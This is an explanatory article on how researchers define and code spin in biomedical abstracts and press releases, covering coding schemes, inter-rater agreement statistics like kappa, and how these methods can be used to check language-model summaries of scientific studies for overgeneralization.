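# Using methods for detecting spin in science writing to evaluate summaries by language models

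## What spin is and how researchers code it

Spin is reporting that makes a result look more favorable than the evidence supports, whatever the motive. Researchers, mostly in medicine, check abstracts, articles and press releases against written rules and record where the wording goes beyond the study's evidence. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, found 35 reports that had measured spin in biomedical publications, all but one of them published since 2007. Language models now summarize scientific studies for the public, and researchers have begun to check those summaries for spin in much the same way.

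An invented finding shows what the rules look for. Researchers survey 1,200 retired teachers in one city. Of the 600 who garden every week, 120 report poor sleep; of the 600 who don't, 200 do. The abstract concludes that, in this group, weekly gardening "was associated with" less poor sleep, and it recommends nothing. Here are three summaries of it:

- "In a survey of 1,200 retired teachers, weekly gardeners reported poor sleep less often than the others."
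- "Gardening improves sleep."
- "Retired teachers who gardened every week reported poor sleep less often. If you sleep badly, take up gardening."

The survey supports everything in the summary that begins "In a survey". "Gardening improves sleep" is a causal overstatement, because it states that one thing causes another when the study showed only a correlation. It is also an overgeneralization, a claim that covers more people, times or conditions than the claim in the source text (the abstract or article that a summary is meant to represent). It leaves out the teachers, the city and the past tense, and so becomes a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "most". "People who garden sleep better" makes no causal claim, but it is still an overgeneralization because it extends a finding about one city's retired teachers to everybody. The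 summary that ends "take up gardening" reports the finding correctly but adds inflated advice, a recommendation to readers that is more direct than any in the source text.

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of spin. Of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, 20 defined it as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and misleads readers, nine as a mismatch between results and conclusions, three as unwarranted causal claims and three as overinterpretation. The most influential definition comes from *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) and was written for trials that had failed to show what they set out to show. It counts spin regardless of the writers' reasons, "whatever their motive", as do later frameworks. For example, *Classification and prevalence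 of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) includes spin that is "either intentional or unintentional". Coders can therefore apply the definition to machine-generated text by reading only the words, though whether the resulting score measures honesty is a separate question.

### Five research terms

In a randomized trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting such trials, call well-run ones the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare. In an observational study, researchers record what people do anyway. The teachers in the survey chose for themselves whether to garden. Gardening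 may help them sleep, but people who sleep well may also have more energy to garden, and good health may explain both. Researchers can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, so "improves" is too strong a word for its result.

A trial usually measures many outcomes, and the primary outcome is the one that the researchers name in advance as the main test of the treatment. By the usual convention, a result is statistically nonsignificant when its p-value is 0.05 or more. This means that if the treatment did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in at least 5% of trials. Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because a useless treatment tested on twenty independent outcomes has about a 64% chance of reaching significance on at least one of them, so a researcher who could pick the outcome afterwards would often have a significant result to report.

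Authors often wrongly describe a nonsignificant result as showing "no difference". In an example from Lazarus and colleagues, a study of 352 patients with mechanical or biological replacement heart valves described mortality in the two groups as "statistically similar". The estimated ratio of the death rates was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.79 to 1.86. One group's death rate could have been anywhere from 21% lower than the other's to 86% higher, so the study did not show that mortality was similar.

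Much of this research reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *What are the odds you will read this article?* gives the example of rolling a six, which has a probability of 1/6 and odds of 1/5. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The odds of poor sleep are 120 to 480, or 0.25, among the gardeners and 200 to 400, or 0.50, among the other teachers, so the odds ratio is 0.5. The gardeners' risk of poor sleep is 20%, against 33% for the other teachers, so they are 0.6 times as likely to sleep badly, not half as likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks when the event is rare, below about 10% according to *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research*. Spin is often more common than that, so an odds ratio of 5 for spin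 in two sets of summaries seldom means that spin is five times as common in one set as in the other.

### How a coding study runs

Researchers begin with a coding framework, a set of written rules that trained readers, called coders, use to sort statements into fixed categories. Good rules cover borderline cases in advance. Lazarus and colleagues coded language as causal if it had any of three features: a modal verb with the treatment as subject and the outcome as object ("could shorten"), a word that implies cause ("effective", "improve", "enhance"), or a tone that implies a strong result ("this study shows that"). Under these rules, "gardening improves sleep" is causal because of its verb, but "gardening was associated with better sleep" is not. They did not count sentences that say only that patients showed improvement after treatment. They also exempted studies that had used certain statistical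 methods for drawing causal conclusions without randomization.

Other frameworks grade statements on a scale rather than passing or failing them. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) sorted advice into four levels, from lowest to highest: none, implicit, explicit but aimed at someone other than the public, and explicit and aimed at the reader, such as "Take up gardening". Coders can use these levels to compare texts. If a press release scores higher than its journal article, it has added or strengthened advice.

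The coders then pilot the rules on a few texts and fix any that don't work. Lazarus and colleagues used 15 articles. *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies* (Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues, 2026) covered 26 reviews in dentistry, and two coders first practiced on five reviews from outside that sample. The researchers also defined the vague word "wide" numerically, counting a confidence interval for a ratio as wide when its ends were more than 1.0 apart. Many teams skip the pilot. Chiu and colleagues could examine the method in 34 reports. In 23 of these, the researchers had written their own rules, and only 11 of those 23 sets of rules were piloted or tested for reliability.

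Two coders then read the same texts independently. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each press release with its article and news stories, so all 462 press releases would take nearly 1,400 hours even at three hours each. They had a second coder repeat only about a quarter of the coding.

Blinding means hiding information that might sway coders, such as who paid for a trial or who wrote a summary. A coder who knows that a chatbot wrote the text may look harder for faults or make allowances. Only two of the 34 reports blinded their coders to author, funder or journal. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, registered their criteria in advance and had two experts code the texts. As a check, a third researcher who did not know where the texts came from coded 100 of them.

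When coders disagree, they discuss the case until they agree or ask a third person to decide. The final codes don't show how hard the coding was, so researchers have to compute agreement on spin itself from the codes assigned before discussion. The methods section of Galdino-Santos and colleagues reports high agreement on which reviews to include and on their quality and risk of bias, but gives no figure for agreement on spin.

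### Kappa, and why rare categories are hard

The plain percentage of texts on which two coders agree flatters them, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts the agreement to expect from chance:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the coders agreed, and p_c is the share on which they would agree by chance if each had kept their own number of yeses and noes but assigned them to texts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

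Suppose two coders judge 100 summaries for spin. Both say yes to 40 and no to 40, and they disagree on 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of those. Each coder says yes 50 times in total, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for yes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for no, or 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. Now suppose spin is rare. Both coders say yes to 5 summaries and no to 85, and they disagree on 10, with each saying yes to 5 of those. Agreement rises from 80 summaries to 90, but each coder says yes only 10 times, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44.

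| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Both coders say no | 40 | 85 |
| Coders split | 20 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 80% | 50% |

The bottom row uses a measure that Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) recommend alongside kappa in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. It is twice the number of cases both raters marked yes, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements. They show how uneven answers affect kappa using real data from two examiners who judged whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that passes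 and failures were about equally common, but kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

Some statisticians consider this a fault in kappa. If nearly all the texts are free of spin, two expert coders will agree on that nearly every time, and the formula attributes much of this agreement to chance even though it comes from skill. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes this objection and adds that real raters do not guess in the way the chance term assumes. One alternative, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, is twice the observed agreement minus one. It would give the common category 0.60 and the rare one 0.80, reversing their order.

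That reversal would be misleading for spin, because readers want to know whether a second coder would flag the same texts as the first, and in the rare case that happened half the time. Rare categories are hard to code reliably because a few errors, which matter little among 85 clean texts, can equal the number of texts in the category. Lazarus and colleagues found causal language in 68 of 128 abstracts but a misleading description of the study's design in just one, so a single error could have doubled the second count or reduced it to zero.

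Rarity isn't the only thing that lowers agreement between coders. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 11% of titles, with a kappa of 0.65, and in 54% of the articles' conclusions, with a kappa of 0.77. As expected, agreement was lower where spin was rarer. But their lowest kappa, 0.64, was for the results sections of abstracts, where spin was common, at 41%. Some passages are harder to judge even when spin is common in them. An average such as the 0.88 that Sumner and colleagues report therefore indicates good agreement overall but doesn't guarantee it for the rarest codes.

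### Two kinds of fidelity

A coder can judge whether a summary goes too far by comparing it with the source's claims or with the study's evidence. A summary has fidelity to the source's claims if it claims no more and no less than the source text does, and fidelity to the evidence if it claims no more and no less than the study's data and design support. If the source itself contains spin, a summary that repeats it exactly is faithful only to the claims, and one that corrects it is faithful only to the evidence.

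The frameworks differ in what they compare a text with. Those that grew out of clinical trials compare an abstract's wording with the study's results and design, so they test fidelity to the evidence. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline, while warning that many articles already exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise did not judge whether the original authors' generalizations were warranted. With this method, coders don't need to be experts in every field, but a summary can pass the test by faithfully copying a bad abstract.

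### Language models and preference training

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting, adding the result to the text and predicting again. To get a summary, a user gives the model an abstract or article with an instruction, and the model continues from there. Its wording depends on the source and on patterns it learned in training, including patterns from press releases, news stories and abstracts.

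Developers then usually train the model further to give answers that people like better. In preference training, people choose between two answers to the same request. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that this encourages overgeneralization, because raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a hedged and narrow one. This is only a possible explanation for their results, since their experiment compared models as users find them and did not vary the training.

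## The classification of spin in reports of clinical trials

In 2010, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues published the best-known scheme for coding spin, which was designed for randomized trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Chiu and colleagues examined the methods of 34 reports and found that nine used this scheme, including the original, and that every team that graded the severity of spin in trials relied on it. Spin is easier to identify in these trials because the researchers chose the primary outcome in advance and found no significant effect on it. If they still present the treatment as a success, a coder can look for how they did so.

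*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* defines spin to include presenting the treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, and drawing readers' attention away from nonsignificant results. Authors can therefore spin a trial without writing a false sentence, by putting a true but minor result where readers expect the main one.

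### Strategies and grades

Khan and colleagues, who applied the scheme to cardiovascular trials, group the strategies under three headings:

- The authors stress some other result that did reach significance, such as a secondary outcome, a subgroup of patients or the change within the treated group alone.
- They read the nonsignificant result as proof that two treatments work equally well, or that the new one does no harm.
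- They claim that the treatment works regardless, with or without admitting that the primary outcome was nonsignificant.

Secondary outcomes and subgroups mislead because a trial has so many of them that a few will probably reach significance by luck. Improvement within the treated group misleads because the comparison group may have improved just as much, since many people recover on their own and people often join a trial when their symptoms are at their worst. Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, found that authors oversold nonsignificant results in 123 of 160 abstracts, mostly by pointing to improvement within the robot group.

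To show that two treatments work about equally well, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then recruit enough patients to rule it out. Coders who use the scheme normally exclude such trials, because a nonsignificant difference means something else there. They also exclude trials with no clear primary outcome. *“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) covered 71 eligible trials of treatments for foot, leg and pressure ulcers, 43 of which had no single stated primary outcome. The reports of those 43 trials included a median of nine outcomes in the main text and three in the abstract. At least one nonsignificant result appeared in 74% of the main texts but in only 28% of the abstracts, so the scheme excluded some of the reports where spin was most likely.

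Coders grade spin by extent, which is the number of sections that contain it, and by severity, which depends on the conclusion. Spin is high if the authors do not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, express no uncertainty and call for no further trials. It is moderate if they do not acknowledge the result but do express uncertainty or call for further trials. Later teams word the lowest grade differently. Lockyer and colleagues require an acknowledgment, some uncertainty and a call for further trials, while Khan and colleagues join the first two conditions with "or". Under the stricter wording, read literally, authors who admit the nonsignificant result and then confidently promote the treatment do not fit any grade, so their spin is classified as "none" by default.

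Of 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006, 72 qualified for the original sample. The table compares the figures from this sample with those of the two later teams.

| Section with spin | Original 72 reports | Khan and colleagues, 93 reports | Lockyer and colleagues, 28 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) | 10 (11%) | not given |
| Abstract, results | 27 (38%) | 38 (41%) | not given |
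| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58%) | 45 (48%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Main text, results | 21 (29%) | 35 (38%) | 8 (29%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43%) | 35 (38%) | 16 (57%) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50%) | 50 (54%) | 17 (61%) |

In 17 of the original 72 abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. The percentages are rough because there were so few reports. For example, the 95% confidence interval for spin in abstract conclusions runs from 46% to 70%.

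Later papers restate these figures differently. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate of spin as about 60% of abstracts, which is close to the figure for conclusions. Lockyer and colleagues give 49 of 72 abstracts, or 68%, presumably by counting spin in either the results or the conclusions. The two numbers are compatible, but anyone comparing other texts with "the rate of spin in abstracts" has to know which one is meant.

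### One abstract with and without spin

Yun and colleagues reprint an abstract from a 2002 breast cancer trial beside a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The trial compared two drugs, their names masked as treatment A and comparator B, in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast an event occurs in two groups, was 0.92, so progression was about 8% slower with treatment A. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14 and the p-value was .43, so the trial had not shown that either drug was better.

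| Version with spin | Neutral version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| On time to progression, A "was as effective as comparator B" | A "was not more effective than comparator B" | Removes a claim of equivalence |
| No mention of time to treatment failure | Median 4.6 months with A, 3.3 with B, P = .69 | Restores a nonsignificant secondary outcome |
| No mention of deaths | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B | Restores a result that did not favor A |
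| "Clinical benefit" in 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B, P = .26 | Deleted | Removes a nonsignificant difference that favored A |
| Among patients who responded, median response of 19.0 months with A, 10.8 with B | Deleted | Removes a comparison within a selected subgroup |
| Conclusion: A was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring treatment A" | A "was not more effective than comparator B" | Removes equivalence and a hint of superiority |
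| A "represents an additional treatment option" | Deleted | Removes a recommendation |

Both versions keep the one significant result in A's favor, a longer average duration of response across all patients. The original conclusion contains no acknowledgment of the nonsignificant primary outcome, no real uncertainty and no call for another trial, so it meets the conditions for high spin.

The neutral version is also inaccurate, because it describes treatment A as "not more effective" when the trial only failed to establish a difference. The confidence interval still allows for progression 26% slower with A. It would have been accurate to write that the trial did not show treatment A to be more effective. The rewriters also added two results and deleted two others, so if people respond differently to the two versions, the cause could be either the language or the selection of facts.

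### The extension to systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis pools their results into one estimate. Reviews can contain kinds of spin that a report of a single trial can't. For example, a review can quote the most favorable studies instead of the pooled result, or leave out of its conclusion that most of the studies were weak. Yavchitz and colleagues published a separate classification for reviews in 2016. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* (Pires, Galdino‐Santos and colleagues, 2026) sets out its three domains, with one list of items for abstracts and a longer one for full texts.

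| Domain | Example | Items for abstracts | Items for full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | Leaving out a wide confidence interval | 8 | 10 |
| Misleading interpretation | Claiming a benefit despite a high risk of bias in the studies | 10 | 13 |
| Inappropriate extrapolation | Applying the findings to a different population | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | 21 | 28 |

Yavchitz and colleagues ranked the items by asking members of the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews, to sort examples by severity. The respondents rated unsupported recommendations for clinical practice as the most severe, followed by titles that claim an unsupported benefit, and then selective reporting or overemphasis of results that favor the treatment.

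Six more types complete the list of the nine most severe. Two concern harm. One is claiming safety from nonsignificant results with a wide confidence interval, and the other is reporting harms selectively so that the treatment looks safe. Two more claim a benefit, one despite a high risk of bias in the studies and the other despite signs that unfavorable results went unpublished. The last two extrapolate, one from the treatments reviewed to a different treatment and the other from a laboratory marker or single outcome to the disease as a whole. An abstract has high spin if it contains any of the nine types and low spin if it contains only other types.

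The grade matters because the full list mixes exaggerated claims with missing information. Galdino-Santos and colleagues found spin in 24 of 26 abstracts of dental reviews (92%). One of the two most common items, found in nine abstracts, was a failure to report conflicts of interest, while only six abstracts contained an unsupported recommendation for practice. A missing disclosure is a fault, but it doesn't make a treatment look better in the way an unsupported recommendation does. Pires and colleagues found spin in 12 of 13 abstracts, most often because the abstract omitted how many studies or patients contributed to the main result, and they graded three of the 13 as high.

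### What "validated" means here

Chiu and colleagues call the 2010 scheme "valid and reliable" and describe three later instruments, including the one for reviews, as valid. They also note that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet replicated the instrument for reviews, and that researchers acknowledged that assessing spin is subjective. Pires and colleagues cite repeated use in dentistry as support for that instrument's validity, but repeated use shows only that researchers find a checklist convenient, not that it measures the right thing.

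A coding scheme for spin is reliable if different coders assign the same codes to the same text. It is valid if the codes identify text that makes a treatment look better than the evidence supports. A scheme can be reliable without being valid, because coders can consistently apply a bad rule.

Most of the published evidence concerns reliability, which is fairly good at the level of whole sections. Khan and colleagues found a kappa of 0.77 for main-text conclusions, but the confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.91, so agreement could be anywhere from middling to excellent. Lockyer and colleagues report 0.62 to 0.76, depending on the section. These figures measure agreement on whether a section contains spin, and coders who agree on that may still disagree about which strategy was used.

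Tier and colleagues measured agreement on each item of a seven-item checklist that draws on the 2010 scheme. They had expanded the definitions to reduce ambiguity, and the coders had practiced on five other trials.

| Item | Abstracts coded as spin | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits primary outcomes | 49% | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Omits nonsignificant primary results | 53% | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Omits primary results that favor the comparison treatment | 1% | 92.5% | 0.10 |
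| Stresses other, significant outcomes | 30% | 83.1% | 0.60 |
| Does not mention adverse events | 90% | 95.6% | 0.78 |
| Presents a nonsignificant primary result as effective | 77% | 72.5% | 0.35 |
| Recommends a treatment without a clinically important effect | 23% | 73.8% | 0.28 |

The kappa of 0.10 is low mainly because the category is rare, since only six trials had any result that favored the comparison treatment. Rarity can't explain the kappa of 0.35 for presenting a treatment as effective despite a nonsignificant result, because coders found this in most abstracts. This item is also the closest to what people usually mean by spin. Coders agreed most on whether an abstract mentions adverse events, which they can check by searching for a few words. They agreed much less when they had to judge tone or decide what counts as a recommendation.

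The coders' difficulties were often practical. More than a quarter of the trials named no primary outcome, and some had over 20 outcomes to choose from. Coders confused "negative" results, which favored the comparison treatment, with nonsignificant ones. On unfamiliar scales, they sometimes mistook a worse score for a better one. They also disagreed about phrases such as "seems promising in gait rehabilitation", which one person may read as advice and another as a polite way to end an abstract. Clearer rules could reduce some of these errors and disagreements, but vague praise will remain hard to code.

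Discussion between coders can quickly raise their measured agreement. Pires and colleagues began with a kappa of 0.70 and reported 0.94 after meeting to standardize how they read the criteria. The increase may mean that the rules had become clearer, or only that the two coders had learned each other's habits. The only way to tell would be to have a new coder apply the written rules without other guidance.

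Different teams get very different results. Khan and colleagues found spin in 53 of 93 cardiovascular abstracts (57%), while *Evaluation of "Spin" in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* reports it in 18 of 66 (27%) for cardiology trials that also had nonsignificant primary outcomes. The samples differed, so differences between coders may not explain the whole gap. Teams also add their own categories. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, the most common type was optimistic language (20 of 71 trials), such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging". Researchers don't agree on which words are too optimistic. PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle* compares a list of 25 hype words, such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", with another team's list of 139 adjectives that includes "reproducible"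 and "systematic".

### Whether spin changes readers' judgments

To find out whether spin misleads readers, researchers have to show people reports of the same trial with and without it. Boutron and colleagues did this in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), a randomized experiment with 300 clinicians. The breast cancer abstract comes from the 30 pairs of spun and neutral abstracts they made for the experiment. Yun and colleagues later gave these pairs to language models.

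The registered plan, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, describes how the experimenters made the pairs of abstracts. They chose 30 published abstracts of cancer trials with two groups, at least 100 patients, a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion. They classified the spin as high in the ten abstracts whose conclusions did not acknowledge the nonsignificant result, and as low in the other 20. One researcher followed written guidelines to rewrite each abstract without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and another checked the result. They then removed the title, authors and journal from both versions and replaced the names of the treatments. The trials' own authors therefore wrote the spin, although The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*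 describes the experimenters as adding it.

One of the guidelines was "Delete linguistic spin". The PLOS Blogs post points out that the researchers applied this guideline to six of the 30 abstracts without explaining it, and that authors may not notice their own spin. A year later, Boutron and colleagues gave examples of linguistic spin, including "excellent" results and "a trend toward significance".

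The participants were corresponding authors of published trials, investigators on registered trials and reviewers for a French national grant program, so they had more practice at reading trials than most doctors. They did not know the purpose of the study. Half of the 300 participants each read one abstract with spin, and the other half each read one without it. They all answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The main question was whether treatment A would benefit patients. The others were about the rigor of the methods, the importance of the study, the reader's interest in the full article and whether another trial would be worthwhile.

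Readers of the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% CI 0.07 to 1.35). They were also 0.77 points more interested in the full article. They rated the trial 0.59 points *less* rigorous, although Tier and colleagues report the opposite in their summary of this experiment. The ratings of importance and of the need for another trial did not differ significantly. Perhaps some of these experts noticed the overselling and marked the study down for it, but still came away with a better opinion of the treatment.

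This is the best evidence that the scheme identifies something that matters to readers, but the effect was modest. The researchers had planned for a difference of one point. The observed difference of 0.71 points is a little over a quarter of the standard deviation suggested by a pilot study (2.5), and the confidence interval reaches almost to zero. The experiment also didn't validate the individual codes. The plan called for only five readers per version of each abstract, too few to tell which abstracts misled people. Each rewrite also removed several kinds of spin together, so claims of equivalence, for example, might account for most of the effect and flattering subgroup results for almost none of it.

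Other experiments found similar effects. According to a post on a BMJ blog, physiotherapists were moderately less confident in a treatment after reading an abstract without spin. The effects were larger among patients and caregivers who read news stories about drug studies. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”* reports differences of 1.7 points for stories about preclinical studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomization and 2.3 for later randomized trials. Laypeople may be easier to mislead than cancer specialists, but the larger effects could also be due to the different kind of text they read. All these experiments measured readers' opinions, and Chiu and colleagues found very little research on whether spin changes the treatments that doctors choose.

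## The comparison of press releases with the studies behind them

In their 2014 study, Sumner and colleagues compared the strength of the same claim in the journal article, the university's press release and the news stories that followed. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated only if its claim was stronger than the article's. For example, if a study found a correlation between stress and drinking wine, and a newspaper wrote that wine causes stress, the coders checked whether the press release had already made the causal claim. Researchers can test a language model in the same way by replacing the press release with the model's summary.

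The sample was the 462 press releases on published health studies that 20 leading UK research universities issued in 2011. A search of the national press found 668 news stories about the same studies.

### The codes

The coders looked for advice to change behavior, causal claims from correlational studies, and claims about people from studies of animals, cells or computer simulations. The table lists the levels of each code from weakest to strongest. The examples in quotation marks come from Sumner and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

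| Code | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | |
| | Implicit | "mid-late childhood may be the best bet for childhood obesity prevention" |
| | Explicit, but not to the public | "ambulatory monitoring is recommended for most patients" |
| | Explicit, to the reader or public | "children who are thirsty should be encouraged to drink water" |
| Causal claim | No statement | |
| | No relation | Wine has no relation to cancer risk |
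| | Correlational | "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" |
| | Ambiguous | "drinking wine linked to cancer risk" |
| | Conditional | "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" |
| | Can cause | "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" |
| | Causal | "drinking wine increases cancer risk" |
| Claim about people | Explicitly non-human | Stress in pregnant rats affects their pups |
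| | Implicitly human | "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby" |
| | Explicitly human | "a pregnant woman's stress" |

In the abstract of the survey of retired teachers, gardening "was associated with" less poor sleep. A press release headed "Gardening may improve sleep" would count as exaggerated, because "may" is two levels higher than "was associated with".

Coders recorded the strongest advice anywhere in a text. For causal claims, they read the whole abstract and discussion of the journal article, but only the title and first two sentences of press releases and news stories, where writers usually put the main claim. A causal headline therefore does not count as exaggeration if the article has one causal sentence deep in its discussion, even if its abstract is cautious.

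The coders have to read whole statements, because single words are a poor guide to a statement's strength. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, turned the Cardiff codes into a word list and applied it to 61 press releases about a brain disease linked to repeated head impacts. Each listed word scores 0, 1 or 2 points, and a text's score is the average. Of the press releases, 39 (64%) scored higher than the matching abstracts. But the cautious phrase "associated with an increased risk" scores 0 for "associated", 2 for "increased" and 1 for "risk", so its average is 1, the same as for "suggests". The press release with the most "severe" spin contained only one listed word.

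### How closely the news followed

Two later studies used nearly the same codes. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, analyzed 582 news stories and 534 press releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, analyzed 348 press releases from the original 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text.

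| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | | | |
| Press releases exaggerated | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| News exaggerated, if press release was | 58% | 46% | 49% |
| News exaggerated, if press release was not | 17% | 25% | 60% |
| Odds ratio (95% CI) | 6.5 (3.5–12) | 2.4 (1.3–4.5) | 0.7 (0.3–1.5) |
| **Causal claims** | | | |
| Press releases exaggerated | 33% | 21% | 27% |
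| News exaggerated, if press release was | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| News exaggerated, if press release was not | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| Odds ratio (95% CI) | 20 (7.6–51) | 11 (3.9–30) | 24 (9.0–62) |
| **Claims about people** | | | |
| Press releases exaggerated | 36% | 11% | 21% |
| News exaggerated, if press release was | 86% | too few | 72% |
| News exaggerated, if press release was not | 10% | too few | 9% |
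| Odds ratio (95% CI) | 56 (15–211) | too few | 27 (6.1–116) |

Each percentage covers only the press releases to which the code applied. For example, the 40% for advice in 2011 is 85 of the 213 press releases for which at least one of the three texts gave advice. Those 85 are 18% of all 462 press releases. In the 2011 university sample, news stories were 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate a causal claim if the press release had done so, although the odds ratio is 20.

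The results for causal claims are very similar across the three samples. Journalists rely heavily on press releases, so they likely copied much of the exaggeration from them. The results don't prove this, though, since some journal articles may lead press officers and journalists to overstate the findings independently.

The link for advice disappeared in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that the way advice was coded is the reason. If a study associates chocolate with a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much of it. The coders would count that warning as exaggeration if the journal article did not contain it. Advice can also legitimately change with the audience. *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (2021) gives an example of exaggerated advice in which the abstract tells manufacturers to stop adding unnecessary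 sugar to children's drinks, while the press release tells parents to dilute fruit juice. The press release is more direct, but parents can't change a manufacturer's recipe. A chatbot that summarizes a study for a patient is also writing for a new audience, so evaluators need to check the advice itself when a chatbot scores high for inflated advice.

The share of the universities' press releases on non-human studies that made claims about people fell from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues credit a 2014 agreement in which UK institutions promised to be open about animal research. Before then, some press officers had apparently left out the animals to avoid drawing attention to laboratories, rather than to impress readers.

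Coders also agreed less about news than the overall kappa of 0.88 suggests. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) reports that coders of the 2011 university sample agreed on exaggeration of causal claims in 89.5% of press releases but only 75.4% of news stories. If each coder judged about a third of the stories exaggerated, close to the published rate, 75.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45.

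### Whether exaggeration brings coverage

In the 2011 university sample, press releases with exaggeration were not significantly more likely to lead to news coverage than those without it. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, against 50% of the others. The differences for advice and for claims about people were also about 7 percentage points. The replication found differences of 1 to 12 points, which were also nonsignificant. Among the journals' press releases, those with exaggerated advice received less coverage than the rest (34% against 53%).

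Bratton and colleagues conclude that, for news coverage, there "appears to be no benefit to exaggerating results." This is too strong, because the evidence rules out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. For causal claims in 2011, the confidence interval runs from 9 points less coverage for exaggerated releases to 22 points more. Exaggerated releases got more coverage in all six comparisons in the two university samples. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of 129 university press releases from 2015, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news (95% CI 1.02 to 2.04).

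Only about one press release in seven contained caveats, so the 2016 study combined the university and journal samples to analyze them. Press releases with a caveat about a causal claim received news coverage more often than those without one (63% against 47%). For caveats about advice, the difference was not significant (48% against 56%). News stories were also more likely to include a caveat about causation when the press release had one (46% against 10%).

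All these comparisons are observational, and press officers don't choose their wording at random. They may exaggerate most when a study is dull. Exaggeration could then increase coverage of dull studies considerably, even if they still got no more coverage than interesting ones. Press officers may also add caveats mainly to studies they already expect to attract attention. To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to compare coverage of the same study with different press releases, or assign the wording at random.

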